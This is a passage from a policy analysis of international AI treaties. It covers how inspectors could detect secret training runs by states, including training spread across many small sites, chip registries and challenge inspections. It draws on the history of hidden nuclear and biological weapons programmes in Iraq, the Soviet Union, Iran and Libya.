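Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported the most specific result, saying that Trump and Xi both wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That rule covers how armies use AI. It doesn't limit training, and inspectors couldn't check it by visiting data centres.

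Treaty inspectors for AI exist only in proposals, some of which would require little of states. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines a deal in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above an agreed size. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access when they didn't match. Neither country would have to stop training. Daley thinks such a deal is plausible only while neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A state that did expect this would have a strong reason to hide its biggest run, since declaring it would warn the rival in time to respond.

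### Domestic law is no excuse

Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, bars a state from invoking "the provisions of its internal law" to justify breaking a treaty. China is a party to the convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts much of the convention as customary law, which binds states without a signature. If France joined a treaty that capped training runs and its defence ministry used ASGARD to exceed the cap, the military exemption in the EU's AI Act would not excuse the breach, because it frees the ministry only from the Act.

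However, breaking a treaty doesn't by itself change what happens inside a country. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated a treaty on consular help for foreigners in the cases of about 50 Mexicans on death row. It ordered American courts to review the cases, even where the prisoners had raised the issue too late under domestic rules. In 2008 the US Supreme Court agreed that the ruling bound the country internationally, but held that American courts did not have to enforce it. Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August.

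Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. But the 1998 US law implementing the convention lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security. A denial would put the United States in breach, but the inspectors would still not get in. No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how such a standoff would end. Something similar could happen at a data centre.

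*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a treaty could make refusing inspection a violation in itself, and that the other parties could presume the refusal concealed a worse one, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. A ministry that turned inspectors away would then keep its model secret but be presumed to be cheating.

### Treaties that exclude the military

An exemption binds inspectors only if the parties write it into the treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, did this in its convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes national defence. Parties also don't have to apply it to work that protects their national security, as long as that work respects international law. The convention sets no limit on training and has no inspectors, but a later treaty with both could copy this wording. A defence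 ministry could then train whatever it liked at a single site without breaking any rule. In the formula for added gain, the cost of being found out by inspectors (C) would be close to zero, so dispersing the training would gain the ministry nothing against them.

Nuclear law has a narrower exclusion. INFCIRC/153 is the International Atomic Energy Agency's model for the inspection agreements it signs with countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. That promise doesn't cover other military uses, such as reactors for submarines. Paragraph 14 lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for such a use, on these terms:

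1. The state tells the agency about the activity and confirms that the material will not go into weapons and that no earlier promise limits it to peaceful use.
2. The two sides agree on when inspections will stop and how the state will report. The agency does not approve the military activity or learn anything classified about it.
3. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material.
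4. Inspections start again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

An AI treaty with a similar clause would let a state withdraw 100,000 H100-equivalents for defence, report the number, and train in secret at one site. Inspectors would know the size of the programme but not its purpose or progress. Dispersal could hide the location, but the state could already keep that secret. It would need to hide only the chips it had not reported. If it declared 100,000 and used 300,000, it would have to hide the other 200,000, which the clause would not cover.

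States may well want such exclusions, because inspections expose secrets. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each side saw that inspections were also a chance to spy. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections, so both countries could openly continue them.

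### A draft treaty with very low limits

The strictest detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. It would limit training runs by size, whoever carries them out. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a five-hundredth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

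To enforce this, the draft would first have intelligence agencies and police find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Governments would then bring the chips together in monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside these facilities. Inspectors would at first rely on permanent physical access to the chips, and features built into the chips might later take over some of the work. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would run the system.

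The proposal also restricts research. It acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

The figure of 16 fits the ban on large runs fairly well. At a third of top speed, 16 H100s perform

16 × 2 × 10^15 × 1/3 ≈ 10^16 operations a second

and would take about three years to reach 10^24 FLOP. One unregistered cluster is therefore a poor way to break the ban. But it would pass 10^22 FLOP in eleven days, so the rule that medium-sized runs need approval would depend heavily on honesty.

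Registration also makes an inspector's job simpler. It is hard to prove that a room full of chips has trained a forbidden model, because the operators can delete files and offer other explanations, but an inspector can prove that the room holds 5,000 unregistered chips by counting them. If a state divided its programme among 20 undeclared sites of 5,000 H100s, each site would be a breach that an inspector could establish on entering. The state could avoid this only by keeping every site at or below 16 H100s.

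The draft treaty's limits also cover distributed training, because it counts chips as one cluster if they work together over a network. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) notes that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". If an inspector finds one small site, its staff can claim that it works alone.

### Six ways to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers rules on computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. It gives inspectors two tasks, to check that a state's declarations are true and to check that they leave nothing out, including hidden data centres and "large, decentralized collections of AI chips". The report, which draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent layers of verification.

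| Layer | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; states may distrust the supplier; old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Show whether the declared work adds up to what the equipment did | Analysis needs separate computers that both sides trust |
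| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Uses human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries find it hard to check |

According to the report, each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself if states built it fully. For dispersed sites, the layers seem much less equally useful. Inspectors can't attach a network tap or a power meter to a site they don't know about. Security features would stay with a chip wherever it went, but they help only with chips that have them. In the next few years, inspectors looking for undeclared sites would therefore have to rely mostly on people.

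The hardware layers are also years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters that count operations, are the least mature. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become common enough. If chipmakers started in January 2027, the meters would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. The hardware may not need to be completely tamper-proof, since nuclear inspectors manage with seals that show whether someone has opened them.

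The three layers that involve people need no new technology, but a state can weaken them by vetting or frightening its staff. Spreading training across many sites requires more accomplices and probably makes them less loyal on average, because a ministry can choose 50 technicians more carefully than 5,000.

### How far small sites could break the limits

Rahman, who works at MIRI, used a simulator to test whether a developer could get around the institute's own draft treaty by keeping every site below the registration limit. The simulator takes the efficiency losses measured in published experiments on multi-site training and extrapolates them to larger models and many more sites. Rahman concludes that small unregistered sites on ordinary internet connections could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, and the thresholds of 10^25 in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53.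 At 10^25 FLOP the hardware would cost about three times as much as a single cluster, and the cost climbs steeply above GPT-4's scale.

The threefold figure matches the one implied by Epoch AI's work on internet training, but this is weak confirmation because both draw on the same experiments by Charles and colleagues. The experiments behind the simulator used models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 sites. Rahman's projections cover models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many sites. Rahman considers the general finding robust, but the exact figures very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

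The FLOP total also overstates how good the resulting model would be. Small sites have little memory, so they train smaller models for longer than is ideal. By Rahman's own measure of quality, a dispersed run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model about as good as a well-planned run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in one place, which is roughly the estimated training compute of GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023. Rahman thinks the measure is too harsh when the extra training is modest, since developers often choose a small model and train it for longer to make it cheaper to use. At 10^26 FLOP, though, the simulated model gets about 50 times the ideal amount of training. The paper's conclusion that such runs could match current frontier models therefore looks too strong, and a state could far exceed a legal limit while remaining well behind the leading companies.

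Some of the simulator's assumptions favour the cheater. They include an unlimited supply of good training text, sites that never fall behind, and a run of up to two years. The last is generous because the risk of exposure builds up. If a programme had a 3% chance of exposure each month (an invented figure), the chance over two years would be

1 − 0.97^24 ≈ 52%

Finishing sooner might not lower the total risk. To finish in six months, the state would need four times as many chips and therefore four times as many sites. If that raised the monthly risk to 12%, the total risk over the six months would be 1 − 0.88^6, or about 54%.

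### Which countermeasures would work against a state?

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against states, and by how much they would burden everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Limit on unregistered memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
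| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Nothing scores "high" against a state. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, because nobody has tried these measures on a hidden training run.

Monitoring the internet comes last because nearly all traffic is encrypted. A monitor would see only how much data each site sent and where it went, and the newer training methods send so little that a small site could look like any other customer. Speed caps would have no effect unless they applied to homes and businesses everywhere.

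Dispersing training makes a chip registry more useful, because small sites need extra chips and a registry would record them. Network monitoring is harder, because it depends on detecting data traffic, which engineers have spent years reducing.

Location checks would make a registry harder to cheat. A trusted server sends a chip a puzzle that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light,

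distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

so a chip that answers within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 km of the server. Several servers can narrow the area further. Operators could stop their chips from answering, but if thousands went silent at once, inspectors would know that something was wrong. A related proposal is to make chips that stop working unless the authorities regularly renew a licence.

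**Memory.** Existing and proposed registration rules measure clusters only by speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site can stay below the limit and still hold a large model. Rahman proposes that sites should also have to register if they have more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A cheater would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. Rahman's May 2026 paper estimates that this would raise the cost of an illegal 10^25 FLOP run by roughly 50%, although MIRI's summary a month earlier said that it "nearly doubles the cost". The rule would affect few others, since research workstations and ordinary AI servers fall well below the limit.

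Rahman cites New START as the precedent for challenge inspections. Under that nuclear treaty, the United States and Russia could make 18 short-notice visits a year. But inspectors could visit only declared bases, and both countries stopped the visits in March 2020, when the pandemic began, and never resumed them. Inspectors in Iraq discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that visits to declared sites can miss a great deal.

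Inspectors would be unlikely to find undeclared sites through random visits. Suppose a state has one hidden site among 1,000 large data centres, and inspectors visit 18 at random. Their chance of finding it is 1.8%. If the state has 20 hidden sites among 20,000 small data centres, 18 random visits have about the same chance of finding at least one. Dispersal creates more sites to find but also more places to search, so inspectors need a lead. If they do find one small site, Rahman thinks its equipment could expose the rest of the network, although they might not be able to prove that the site was part of a network. Rahman also recommends visiting the suspected sites at the same time, because some training methods can continue after losing a few.

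**Whistleblowers.** Rahman suggests encouraging insiders to come forward by copying the reward scheme of the SEC, the American financial regulator, which pays people 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which had passed the Senate by spring 2026, would apply that model to illegal chip exports. Such a scheme would still have difficulty reaching insiders abroad, which is why whistleblowing has a low rating against states.

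### Can anyone count the chips?

Some sceptics think distributed training will defeat controls on computing power altogether. They argue that treaty proposals depend on AI training being large and easy to see, and that satellites and electricity records can no longer reveal a run once a developer can split it among sites too small to register. Better methods will keep shrinking the penalty for splitting runs, while the hardware inspectors need is still years away. Existing tools for spotting training also become less reliable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that identifies AI training in cooperating cloud data centres with 95% accuracy, but accuracy falls when a customer spreads the work across several providers.

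Defenders of the controls answer that a dispersed programme still needs chips, and more of them than a centralised one. MIRI argues that governments would locate a very large share of existing chips at the start of a treaty, leaving a cheater few to hide, and that whistleblowers and inspections would find the rest. It calls a lasting secret "highly unlikely", partly because a cheater would need tens of thousands of sites, each with visiting technicians. Rahman's paper puts the number of sites at hundreds or thousands. It concludes, more cautiously, that no single tool would defeat a determined state, but that a registry, whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary spying could do it together. MIRI is defending its own treaty, and nobody outside MIRI seems to have tested its claim.

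Both sides can be right, because the number of chips depends on where the treaty sets its limit. The next table uses the same assumptions as before: a 90-day run at a third of top speed, a threefold penalty for small sites, and 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents. The last column compares the dispersed total with the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI has traced to Chinese customers.

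| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips at one site | Power at one site | Chips at many small sites | Share of China's traced chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 190 | 0.2 MW | 600 | 0.05% |
| 10^25 | 1,900 | 2 MW | 6,000 | 0.5% |
| 10^26 | 19,000 | 19 MW | 58,000 | 5% |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 100,000 | 100 MW | 300,000 | 27% |

Counting chips would work well against a secret training run the size of Grok 4's, but it would do almost nothing to stop one just above the draft treaty's limit. Governments would have to account for 99.997% of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to be sure that nobody had 600 spare chips.

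But a state hardly needs to disperse a run that small. In the first two rows, even a single site would be below the threshold of about 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably detect a data centre. Dispersal would help there mainly if an inspector arrived, because the staff of a very small site could claim to be within the rules. It helps most against satellites at around 10^26 FLOP and above, where a single site would be conspicuous, but it also requires tens of thousands of extra chips. The threefold penalty is probably too low for the last two rows, since Rahman finds that costs rise steeply at that scale.

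Chips would be harder to count in a state that makes its own. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could legally buy because it was building its own supply. Inspectors would depend largely on China's own declarations to count Chinese-made chips.

The largest gap in any registry would be the chips sold before it began. Today's chips lack location checks and licences, and engineers can add them later only if the chip already has suitable firmware. Rahman notes that a cheater could combine old unregistered chips with new registered ones in a single run, since developers can now train on mixed hardware.

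A strict treaty would also keep hidden chips useful for longer. The computation AI chips deliver per dollar currently grows about 1.37 times each year, so a new chip delivers nearly five times as much per dollar as one from five years earlier (1.37^5 ≈ 4.8). Rahman assumes that under MIRI's treaty this growth would slow to about 6% a year. After five years a new chip would then deliver only about a third more per dollar (1.06^5 ≈ 1.34), and chips a state had hidden on the first day would still be worth using.

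## What do past secret weapons programmes show about dispersal?

Nobody has yet exposed a secret AI training programme, so the nearest evidence comes from states that hid nuclear or biological weapons work. Four such programmes are now fairly well documented. All four used several sites, but they were hidden mainly by means other than dispersal. The dates below are approximate, because governments rarely say when their spies first learned of a programme.

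| Programme | Whom it deceived | For how long | What exposed it | What did most of the hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | Inspectors and foreign intelligence services | 1982–1991 | A lost war, a defector, satellite images, surprise visits | Limits on inspectors; a method that experts thought obsolete |
| Soviet Union, biological (Biopreparat) | Other governments and the Soviet public | 1974–1989 | Defectors | Civilian cover and a treaty without inspectors |
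| Iran, uranium enrichment | Inspectors | 1987–2002 | An exile group, then inspectors' samples | Small workshops that inspectors had no right to enter |
| Libya, uranium enrichment | Inspectors | 1997–2003 | Spies inside its supplier's network | Not much, since American and British intelligence knew by 2000 |

### Iraq and the buildings next door

A simple nuclear bomb needs uranium that is mostly uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq decided to enrich uranium in secret, and began the next year at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre.

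Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iraq's Tuwaitha site twice a year. But the areas Iraq had declared covered little more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne (1992), *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) recount in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* that some of the secret work went on in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited.

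The inspectors couldn't look next door because INFCIRC/153, the model agreement they worked under, limited routine visits to agreed points in declared facilities. Some of the states that negotiated it had worried about industrial espionage, according to the Australian foreign ministry's paper *IAEA Safeguards Additional Protocol*. The agency could ask for a special inspection anywhere in the country, but it had never done so, and no member state had given it evidence that would justify one in Iraq.

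Those limits didn't apply to foreign intelligence services, which missed the programme too. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, attribute this largely to a wrong guess about how Iraq was enriching uranium. Iraq relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, which uses strong magnets to bend a beam of uranium so that lighter and heavier atoms land in different places. The United States had abandoned the method after using it in the Manhattan Project, so few experts expected anyone to choose it. Export controls did not cover the equipment, and Iraq ordered the big iron parts from Europe in a rough form that would not raise suspicion, then finished them at home.

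Iraq went on to build a full-sized plant at Tarmiya, 45 km north of Baghdad, at an estimated cost of $2–3 billion. It had a 175-megawatt substation, more than enough for the 100-megawatt AI site in the earlier examples. During the 1991 Gulf War, analysts thought it might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. They knew where it was but not what it was for. (Only 8 of a planned 70 separators were running by then, so the plant was presumably drawing far less power than it could have.)

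After the war the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and the secret lasted less than two months of actual inspection:

- In May 1991 the first team noticed that Tarmiya's electrical supply was far too large for a transformer factory, which is what Iraq said it was.
- A defector who said he was an electrical engineer on the project described it to Western officials. Veterans of the Manhattan Project studied the team's photographs of the buildings.
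- Satellites then caught Iraq digging up large metal discs that it had buried near Tuwaitha.
- On 28 June inspectors turned up unannounced at a military camp and photographed about 100 trucks driving away with the equipment.

Iraq admitted to the enrichment work on 7 July.

Iraq tried dispersal twice, and neither attempt worked well. It was building a copy of its Tarmiya plant 500 km away at Ash Sharqat. Once the attacking air force understood that Tarmiya mattered, it destroyed both plants, apparently because the buildings were identical. A ministry that built 20 data centres to one design would run the same risk. Epoch AI recognised Amazon's buildings in Mississippi by their shared design. After the war, Iraq buried most of its equipment at sites scattered across the desert. The buried equipment was hard to find, but it was easy to see whenever Iraq moved it, and Iraq eventually handed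 over a list of the locations under threat of tighter sanctions.

The programme employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. If any of them talked to a foreign government before the war, what they said was not enough to reveal the main method.

### The Additional Protocol

The old inspection system rested on an assumption that secret nuclear plants would be beyond most states' means and easy to spot anyway, as the DFAT paper explains. Iraq disproved it. In 1992 the IAEA began requiring states to send in the design of a new nuclear facility much earlier. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can accept on top of its existing agreement. It changed three main things:

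1. The state has to report much more, including its nuclear research, uranium mines, manufacture of centrifuge parts and plans for the next ten years.
2. Inspectors can go anywhere on a declared nuclear site, sometimes with two hours' notice or less.
3. They can also visit other places in the country, usually with 24 hours' notice, to settle a question that the state's answers have left open. At an undeclared place they start by taking environmental samples, which can contain microscopic particles of enriched uranium.

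The sampling method also came from experience in Iraq, where the first sign of enrichment was uranium on the clothes of hostages Iraq had released.

More than 140 states now have a protocol in force, though no state has to accept one. The DFAT paper, written about 11 years after the protocol, says that the major violations since 1997 involved states without one, namely Libya, Iran and probably Syria. That might mean the protocol works, or equally that states planning to cheat don't sign. The paper also argues that stronger access rights would do little good if inspectors had no information about a particular location.

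### Biopreparat and its civilian institutes

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. About two years later the government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that ran dozens of institutes and factories across the country. They worked on vaccines and medicines, and also developed weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek, later said it had employed more than 30,000 people.

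This was the most dispersed of the four programmes, but dispersal seems to have helped mainly by making the cover story believable, since a real pharmaceutical industry also has many institutes. Satellite photographs of an institute could not show whether its fermentation tanks held a vaccine or a weapon, and no foreigner had a right to inspect it.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which was separate from Biopreparat, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some American scientists found that plausible, and the cause remained in dispute until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible.

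In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. He ran only one of the sites, but he knew what the network was for. American and British officials pressed the Soviet government, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four sites, where their hosts denied everything. Alibek, who had helped host the team, defected to the United States the following year and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said.

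For a dispersed AI programme, the risk of exposure would therefore depend more on how many managers understood the whole programme than on the technicians at each site. Biopreparat kept its secret for about 15 years with a very large staff, but few of them could travel to the West, so a country with open borders could not expect the same secrecy.

### Iran and Libya

Both countries bought their first centrifuge technology from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had copied centrifuge designs while working for Urenco, a European enrichment company. A centrifuge is a tube that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium drifts to the wall. Linking many centrifuges together produces highly enriched uranium.

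*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) reports that Iran received its first centrifuge drawings and parts in 1987 and worked in secret for more than 15 years. In August 2002 an exile opposition group announced that Iran was building a nuclear plant at Natanz, and Iran confirmed it the following February. How the group knew is still disputed. According to several accounts, Western intelligence services had already found the site and one of them passed on the information, but no government has published the evidence.

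Before Natanz, Iran did much of its centrifuge work at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran that had supposedly made clocks. Iran at first refused to let inspectors take samples there and renovated the building in the meantime. When inspectors took samples in August 2003, they still found particles of enriched uranium. The workshop's small size and ordinary appearance kept it hidden for years, but inspectors could still detect the past nuclear work there once they knew its location.

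Iran's next secret plant, at Fordow, was a single site inside a mountain near Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran told the IAEA about it in a letter in September 2009, probably because it had learned that other governments knew. Four days later the American, British and French leaders revealed the plant publicly, and American officials said they had been watching it for years. Iran argued that it had not yet been obliged to report the plant, because in 2007 it had gone back to the older rule on when to submit designs. The IAEA replied that a state could not do that on its own.

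Libya's programme was the least secret of the four. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* says American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping equipment there. They had infiltrated his network so thoroughly that they tracked one load of parts from the factory to a ship, the *BBC China*, and had it stopped in 2003. Libya gave up the programme that December. The Butler review, Britain's official inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, praised the uncovering of the network (text printed in The Independent). Libya kept its equipment at a handful of places around Tripoli, but spreading it across more sites would not have hidden what it was buying.

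### Kemp's argument that small plants can't be found

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former adviser to the US State Department, thinks it too reassuring to conclude from those four cases that secret programmes eventually come to light. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly any state could now build basic 1960s-style centrifuges without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Kemp's evidence is the history of centrifuge work in twenty countries. Thirteen of them managed without outside help, according to a summary in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* by Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA.

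Kemp's other main claim is that a small plant would be extremely hard to detect. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's description of a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. The Manhattan Project's gaseous-diffusion plant, which enriched uranium by an older method, had 12,000 workers at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

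Wood and colleagues explain why centrifuge plants are hard to detect. A centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre of floor, compared with about 10,000 for the older kind of plant. That is about the same as a typical food business, so infrared cameras can't pick it out. Its pipes mostly run below atmospheric pressure, so they leak very little, and instruments can't detect the leaks from more than a few kilometres away. Inspectors would therefore need to know roughly where to look. Kemp's review, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), found that nobody had yet deployed a reliable detection system and that simple countermeasures might defeat one.

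Kemp concludes that controls on technology can only delay a determined state, and that governments should do more to address the reasons states want the bomb. Jenkins, who is sympathetic to Kemp, points out that Kemp does not want to abolish the controls.

Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, argues that Khan's sales slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. The designs were poor, the buyers struggled to make them work, and every buyer used the same parts, so intelligence services learned what to look for. He also thinks heat probably revealed Kangson, a suspected enrichment plant in North Korea.

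Kangson is weaker support than it sounds. 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) disputed that the building enriched uranium, though by 2025 the head of the IAEA was describing it as an undeclared enrichment facility. The main building looked complete from the outside by January 2003, but the public did not hear of it until 2018. Kangson still fits Kemp's argument quite well, because outsiders could not identify it with confidence for more than 15 years.

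The Khan evidence doesn't really contradict Kemp either, because it concerns a different kind of state. Libya and Iran bought from a supplier, and spies found them through that supplier. Kemp is worried about states that make everything themselves. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that such states took two years on average to finish a simple design, while Pakistan took six to finish the complicated one that Khan had copied. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that politics and bureaucracy held back Libya, and possibly Iraq, which may help explain why the buyers didn't take the quicker and quieter route.

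Kemp also allows that spies have some chance of finding what instruments miss. He says in MIT News' *Explained* that enrichment takes many people and a lot of time, and that the best information about Iran's programme has come from traditional intelligence rather than inspections.

### How much carries over to AI

**Heat.** An AI site is much hotter than a centrifuge plant. The 10-megawatt site described earlier would fit its chips into about 2,000 square metres, which gives

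10,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 5,000 watts per square metre

or about 30 times the figure for centrifuges and half that for the old gaseous-diffusion plants. To run as cool as a centrifuge plant, the same chips would need 62,500 square metres of floor, nearly nine football pitches. Kemp's argument about instruments therefore doesn't transfer to AI sites of this size. It transfers better to a site of 100 kilowatts or so, where the total is small enough to get lost among restaurants and shops.

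AI training is easier to hide than uranium enrichment in one respect, which is that it leaves less physical evidence. Iran renovated its Kalaye Electric site, but uranium particles still revealed the enrichment work there. A ministry that removed the chips from a data hall and wiped the records would leave no comparable trace, only strong cooling equipment and a large power supply.

**Suppliers.** Nearly any state could make Kemp's centrifuge, but very few could make a leading AI chip. Like Khan's customers, most secret AI programmes would therefore depend on a few factories that rivals already watch. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest looking for sudden surges in a country's chip imports, and list making chips at home as a way to evade this check. China, with Huawei, comes closest to the state Kemp worries about.

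AI research needs very little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an estimate that about half of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s to develop. The paper also argues that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons work, because its only conspicuous physical signs are chips and data centres. A state could hide the research part of a programme in one office, so it would not need to disperse it.

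**Time.** The four programmes ran for roughly 9, 15, 15 and 6 years before they became public, an average of about 11. If the risk of exposure were the same every year, that would be about 9% a year, and over a two-year AI programme the chance would be

1 − 0.91^2 ≈ 17%

This is far below the 52% in the earlier example. The lower figure is a poor guide to what a rival's spies would find, since in Libya's case they knew of the programme roughly three years before the public did. A secret also has to last only until the model is ready, which could take much less time than building a first bomb.

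### The programmes nobody found

The table can only include programmes that were exposed, so the cases help show how secrets come out but are a poor guide to how often they do.

Suppose 20 states had each hidden a programme, ten of them at one site and ten at many, and rivals had found eight of the single-site programmes but only two of the dispersed ones. Dispersal would have worked very well. But a historian who could study only the ten exposed programmes would see two dispersed ones, both of which had failed to stay hidden.

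Jenkins counts nine states that other governments know or suspect to have done secret nuclear work after joining the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Nobody knows how many others avoided suspicion. The number is probably small for nuclear weapons, because a weapon is of little use as a deterrent if nobody knows about it, and a state usually wants to test one. A trained model doesn't need a visible test, and a state could use it for years without announcing it.

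South Africa's nuclear weapons programme came to light mostly by choice, when President F. W. de Klerk announced in March 1993 that the country had built six bombs and taken them apart. Other governments had suspected a programme since the 1970s but did not know how many bombs there were, and the record might still contain only suspicions if de Klerk had kept quiet. South Africa had assembled the bombs in an ordinary-looking building near Pretoria. It had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it built them, so it did not have to hide them from inspectors.

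The public record also leaves out programmes that only intelligence services have found. The Institute for Science and International Security (2018) reported officials as saying that over half of the North Korean nuclear sites known to intelligence agencies were outside the main complex at Yongbyon. Dispersal may therefore have hidden those sites from the public without hiding them from rivals.

Outsiders also sometimes suspect programmes that don't exist. A report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre includes a suspected centrifuge plant in Syria that was really a cotton mill. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials cited aluminium tubes as evidence of a new centrifuge programme, but the tubes were for rockets. Small AI sites would look much more like the ordinary sites around them than Tarmiya did, so a rival searching for them would probably make more of these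 mistakes, and each mistake would make the rival's next accusation easier to deny.

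## When does dispersal beat the other ways to hide or protect a programme?

Iraq, the Soviet Union, Iran and Libya hid their weapons work mainly with cover stories, limits on inspectors and ordinary-looking buildings. A state that wanted to train an AI model in secret would have similar options, most of them cheaper than spreading the training over many sites. Dispersal makes more sense as protection than as concealment, because it can keep a training run going after an attack even if the attacker knows where every site is.

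### Four alternatives

**One hidden site.** A ministry could put all its chips in one place that nobody suspects, as Iran tried to do with its centrifuges at Fordow. Fewer people would need to know, and no data would have to leave the building. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the data centres behind leading models are too large and hot to put underground easily. A smaller programme could still use one site, because open-source analysts reliably find sites only above about 10 megawatts. At a third of top speed, the 10,000 H100-equivalents in a site of that size would perform about 5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. In four months they would match the estimated training compute of GPT-5. A state content with a run of that size has little reason to disperse it.

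**Secret work inside a declared data centre.** Iraq enriched uranium next to buildings that inspectors visited. A state could likewise declare a data centre and lie about what runs there. Without inspectors, this costs almost nothing and hides a programme's purpose and progress, which dispersal hides badly. It can also hide the programme's size, since a 100-megawatt run would be only a tenth of the load at a one-gigawatt campus.

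Inspectors would make a false declaration much harder to sustain. Koopmanschap and Barten expect declared sites to be easier to control under a treaty than hidden sites are to find. Inspectors could install cameras and meters, and repeat some of the declared work to check the results. If they still had doubts, they could cut the power. Much of this equipment isn't ready, though, so in a treaty's early years a false declaration might be easier to sustain than a secret network.

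**An open programme under a military exclusion.** If a treaty exempts defence work, a ministry has no breach to hide from inspectors and so no need to disperse its programme. A state that wants this exemption would do better to bargain for it while the parties are still writing the treaty, although its rivals would get it too.

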